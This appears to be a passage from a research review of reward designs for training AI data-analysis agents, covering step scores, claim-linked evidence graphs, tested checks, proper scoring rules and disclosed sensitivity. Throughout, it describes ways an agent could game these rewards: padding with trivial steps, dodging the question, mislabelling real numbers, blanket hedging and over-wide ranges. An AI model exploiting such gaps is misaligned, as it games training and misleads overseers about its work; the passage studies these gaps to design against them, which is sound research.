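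DataPRM did somewhat better than a majority vote at choosing the best of 16 attempts. Its accuracy was 40.9%, against 38.0% for the vote, on a benchmark of multi-step data questions, and 25.6%, against 23.1%, on a benchmark of scientific analyses. The second difference was only two tasks out of 78.

Qiu and colleagues then trained a model with a reward that was half the score for the final answer and half the average score of the steps. The model reached 78.7% on one test of data analysis and 64.8% on another, and beat the same model trained on final answers alone. Half of the reward still required a reference answer.

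An agent could inflate its average step score by adding easy steps. If it takes four steps and one is a fatal error, the average is 0.75. Six more correct but pointless steps, such as printing the table again, would raise it to 0.9.

### Credit for claims linked to computations

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses the problem that readers often cannot trace an agent's conclusions back to the data. Its agent builds a graph of its evidence as it works, and the system automatically records which computed values depend on which data. The agent attaches sentences to computed values and can derive further claims from those sentences, giving a reason each time.

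The reward has three parts:

reward = share of code steps that run + average score of the derivations + judge's score for the answer

A verifier model gives each derivation +1 if the claim follows from its premises and −0.5 if it does not. A judge model scores the final answer and its evidence against a rubric, giving at most 1. The rubric includes a reference answer, so Jin and colleagues still assume that the question has a correct answer.

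They trained Qwen3-8B with several versions of this method. The table shows the model's average task score and the share of its claims that a judge model could trace to the evidence.

| Training | Task score | Claims traced to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only, no reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 85.3% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 65.4 | 76.5% |
| All three parts of the reward | 73.7 | 87.6% |
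| No examples of complete analyses | 37.8 | 95.0% |

Rewarding only the final answer made both measures worse than using no reinforcement learning. But the last row shows that a model can trace nearly all its claims to evidence and still fail most of its tasks. A model that learns only to support its claims may support claims that do not answer the question.

With this sum, an agent can also score higher by avoiding the question than by trying to answer it. Suppose one agent loads the payroll without an error (1 point), derives from "the payroll lists 200 people" that the firm has more than 100 staff (1 point), and submits that as its answer (0 points). Its total is 2.0. Another agent tries to answer the question. Four of its five code steps run (0.8), two of its three derivations are valid (0.5), and the judge gives its answer 0.6, for a total of 1.9.

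An agent could also attach a false description to a real number. If it labelled the gap of 8,000 as the gap within grades, the system would accept the link because it checks only that the value exists. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the judge, or a human auditor, to notice the error.

### Testing the checks themselves

The checks themselves can be wrong. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weekly report that puts a completion rate at 92% when the rate in the source data is 78%. A check that the file exists would pass this report, and a check that reads the wrong column might too.

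Their system writes checks for each task and tests them before using them. It creates control cases that should pass, error cases that should fail, and boundary cases that narrowly miss a requirement. Language models label these cases without seeing the checks. If a check gives the wrong result, the system proposes a repair. It accepts the repair only if the repair fixes at least one failure, breaks no case that was already right, and leaves no case undecided. It then freezes the checks, so an agent cannot appear to improve because the standard has changed.

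Feng and colleagues used the checks to revise an agent's work and choose among its attempts. The share of tasks that the agent completed successfully in all three runs rose from 45% to 54% on 50 office tasks and from 78% to 84% on a second benchmark. Each round involved many more model calls than an ordinary run, which might have helped by itself. But extra attempts cannot explain the whole gain, because choosing with the checks beat choosing at random among the same attempts by 1.8 points on the office tasks and 2.4 on the second benchmark. The checks and the benchmark's own grader ranked two attempts in opposite orders less than 20% of the time.

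The labels come from models that make mistakes, and the repair rule preserves wrong labels as strictly as right ones. The tests cannot reveal a requirement that the system did not identify, and training would reward a model for finding such gaps. Feng and colleagues did not use the checks for reinforcement learning, and their tasks were office work, not data interpretation.

A developer could adapt the method to questions with open forks by including several defensible answers among the control cases. For the invented payroll, both "women earn 8,000 less on average" and "there is no gap within grades" should pass, while "women earn less than men in the same grade" should fail. A check that rejects either of the first two needs repair. Feng and colleagues did not test this proposal.

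### Credit for a stated distribution

A model could state how likely analysts are to reach each conclusion, rather than choose one itself. The developer then needs a score that rewards honest probabilities. A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if the average penalty is lowest when the stated probability is the true one.

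The Brier score that Starns and colleagues used is proper. With three possible conclusions, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each conclusion and the outcome (1 for the conclusion the analyst reached, 0 for the others). Suppose a developer draws one analyst's conclusion at random, according to the shares in the project on 100 published claims.

| Analyst's conclusion | Share | Penalty for stating 74%, 24% and 2% | Penalty for stating 100%, 0% and 0% |
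|---|---|---|---|
| Claim supported | 74% | 0.126 | 0 |
| No effect or inconclusive | 24% | 1.126 | 2 |
| Opposite effect | 2% | 1.566 | 2 |
| Average | | 0.394 | 0.52 |

Stating the shares honestly brings an average penalty of 0.394, compared with 0.52 for claiming certainty. A reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise would instead favour certainty, because its expected value is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option (*SanSi*, 2026). According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a model that learns from such a reward is likely to become overconfident.

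Both papers describe a simple correction, subtracting the stated probability from the reward. If a model gives "supported" a probability of 90%, it earns 0.1 when that answer matches and loses 0.9 when it does not. If 74% of analysts support the claim, the model loses 0.16 on average, so training lowers the probability. The average reward is zero when the stated probability is 74%.

A developer can also reward a model for its answer and its confidence together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward by Damani and colleagues that gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. A model with a 30% chance of being right that states 30% averages 0.09. It would score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, so it does better to try. If the reward used the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the same honest attempt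 would average about −0.31, and the model would do better to give the deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

A proper rule does not stop a model from ignoring the data. It could state 74%, 24% and 2% for every claim. Its probabilities would be well calibrated, meaning that they match how often each conclusion occurs overall, but they would reveal nothing about any particular claim. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) makes this point about calibration error, which can be zero for a model that always states the same overall rate. The Brier score does reward a model for telling claims apart, but only if the analysts' conclusions differ from claim to claim:

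| How conclusions might divide across 100 claims | Average penalty for stating the pooled shares every time | Average penalty for stating each claim's own shares |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts split 74/24/2 on every claim | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Analysts all support 50 claims and split 48/48/4 on the rest | 0.394 | 0.269 |
| Analysts agree on every claim | 0.394 | 0 |

Even a perfect score would show only that the model can forecast what experts conclude, and experts can be wrong. If every analyst overlooked a flaw like the one in Gao and Xiao's study J, where an "effect" appeared before its supposed cause, the model would get a perfect score for forecasting 100% support for a mistaken conclusion.

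The experiments with these rewards used questions with reference answers, so using the spread of analysts' conclusions as the target is still only a proposal. It would also be expensive, because five analysts per claim give only a rough estimate of the share who reach each conclusion, so it would take more.

### Credit for disclosed sensitivity

An analyst who knows that a result depends on a debatable choice should say so. A reward for this could use the survival rate, the share of valid specifications in which a conclusion keeps its sign and significance. The rewards below are proposals that none of the training experiments above used.

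Rewarding an agent for a high survival rate would encourage it to pad the set with near-copies of a supporting specification, as the trade union could at the invented firm. Even without padding, the agent would learn to prefer safe claims that hardly any choice could overturn. If the agent were instead rewarded for exposing fragile findings, it could add specifications that fail, as the firm's lawyer could. This is the manufactured doubt that Modrák warns about.

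A developer could instead reward an accurate estimate of the survival rate and have a separate system build the specifications. This would stop the agent from padding the set, but the agent could still guess a typical rate every time. The target would also be unreliable. In study J, the survival rate was 47% according to one model and 0% according to another. If the developer used squared error and the second figure, an agent that reported the first would lose 0.22.

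If the reward only penalises overconfidence, the model will hedge every claim with statements like "the result may depend on analytic choices", which is true of almost any study. To prevent this, the developer could give credit only when the agent names the specific analytic choice and states its effect. A program can check the claim "The average gap is 8,000 if the missing men resemble the others and 5,200 if they are all junior" by running both versions. An agent that claimed the gap within grades depends on using the average or the median would lose credit, because the gap is zero either way.

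An agent could also protect itself by giving a very wide range. Lu and colleagues had a similar concern about their own ranges, since a wide enough range will always contain the professionals' figures. They tested the industry ranges on figures from companies they had held back, and on the same figures shifted by multiples of the typical difference between two professionals. The ranges contained 81% of the real figures. They excluded 66% of those shifted by twice the typical difference and 85% of those shifted by three times. A developer could test an agent's range the same way, by checking that it includes most of the independent analysts' results and excludes shifted ones.

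### Checks first, judgement afterwards

These designs require different things from a developer, and researchers have tested some much further than others.

| Design | What the developer needs | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted decisions (Gu and colleagues) | Experts' decisions for each dataset | Benchmark only |
| Professional ranges (Lu and colleagues) | Many professionals' figures | Benchmark and fine-tuning |
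| Several answers (Puri and colleagues) | A list of valid answers | Reinforcement learning on diagnosis, general questions and coding |
| Step scores (Qiu and colleagues) | Labelled steps and reference answers | Reinforcement learning on data analysis |
| Linked claims (Jin and colleagues) | Reference answers, a verifier and a judge | Reinforcement learning on data analysis |
| Tested checks (Feng and colleagues) | Labelled cases for each task | Revising and choosing answers |
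| Forecasts of analysts' conclusions | Several analysts per question | Proposal |
| Disclosed sensitivity | An independent set of specifications | Proposal |

A developer could combine them by giving an attempt no reward unless its code reproduced its numbers, its text matched those numbers and none of its claims contradicted its results. A judge would then score the attempts that passed these checks on their choice of estimand, their reasons for each decision and their disclosure of forks.

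Adding the scores would let good judgement make up for a false claim. Suppose one report on the payroll passes all five checks, which earns 1, and gets 0.6 for judgement, totalling 1.6. Another contains the false claim that women earn less than men in the same grade, so it passes four of the five checks and earns 0.8. Its discussion of the missing records is good enough to get 0.9 for judgement, which brings its total to 1.7. If a report must pass every check to earn any reward, the second report gets zero.

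Lu and colleagues' scoring system includes a milder version of this rule. Eight kinds of mechanical failure, such as a balance sheet that does not balance, limit a spreadsheet's maximum score. One spreadsheet met 96% of the criteria but scored 40 instead of 60 because its balance sheet was wrong in all five forecast years. Removing the limits reversed the order of only 11 of the 276 pairs of AI models and, as expected, 10 of those reversals favoured the model with more mechanical failures.

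There is less evidence from training. Jin and colleagues got better results by rewarding computation and reasoning as well as the answer, but they added the scores instead of making one a condition of another. The best reward in the science experiment by Zijie Chen's group also combined a program with a judge, but it used them for different questions, not for two parts of one interpretation. The sports-data agent's training comes closer to such a condition, because its attempts had to meet basic requirements before they went to the judge.

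A strict condition can also exclude good work. Experienced analysts triggered at least one of Lu's limits in 17% of their attempts, compared with 10% for the best AI agent, Claude Fable 5, even though the analysts' average score was 88.3 and the agent's was 53.4. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference in failures to formatting, which people who build spreadsheets by hand get wrong more often. If every failure had meant a score of zero, the system would have discarded some of the best work over details. A developer would therefore need to give a zero only for errors that undermine the conclusion, and test the checks on sound analyses by several people before using the checks to train a model.
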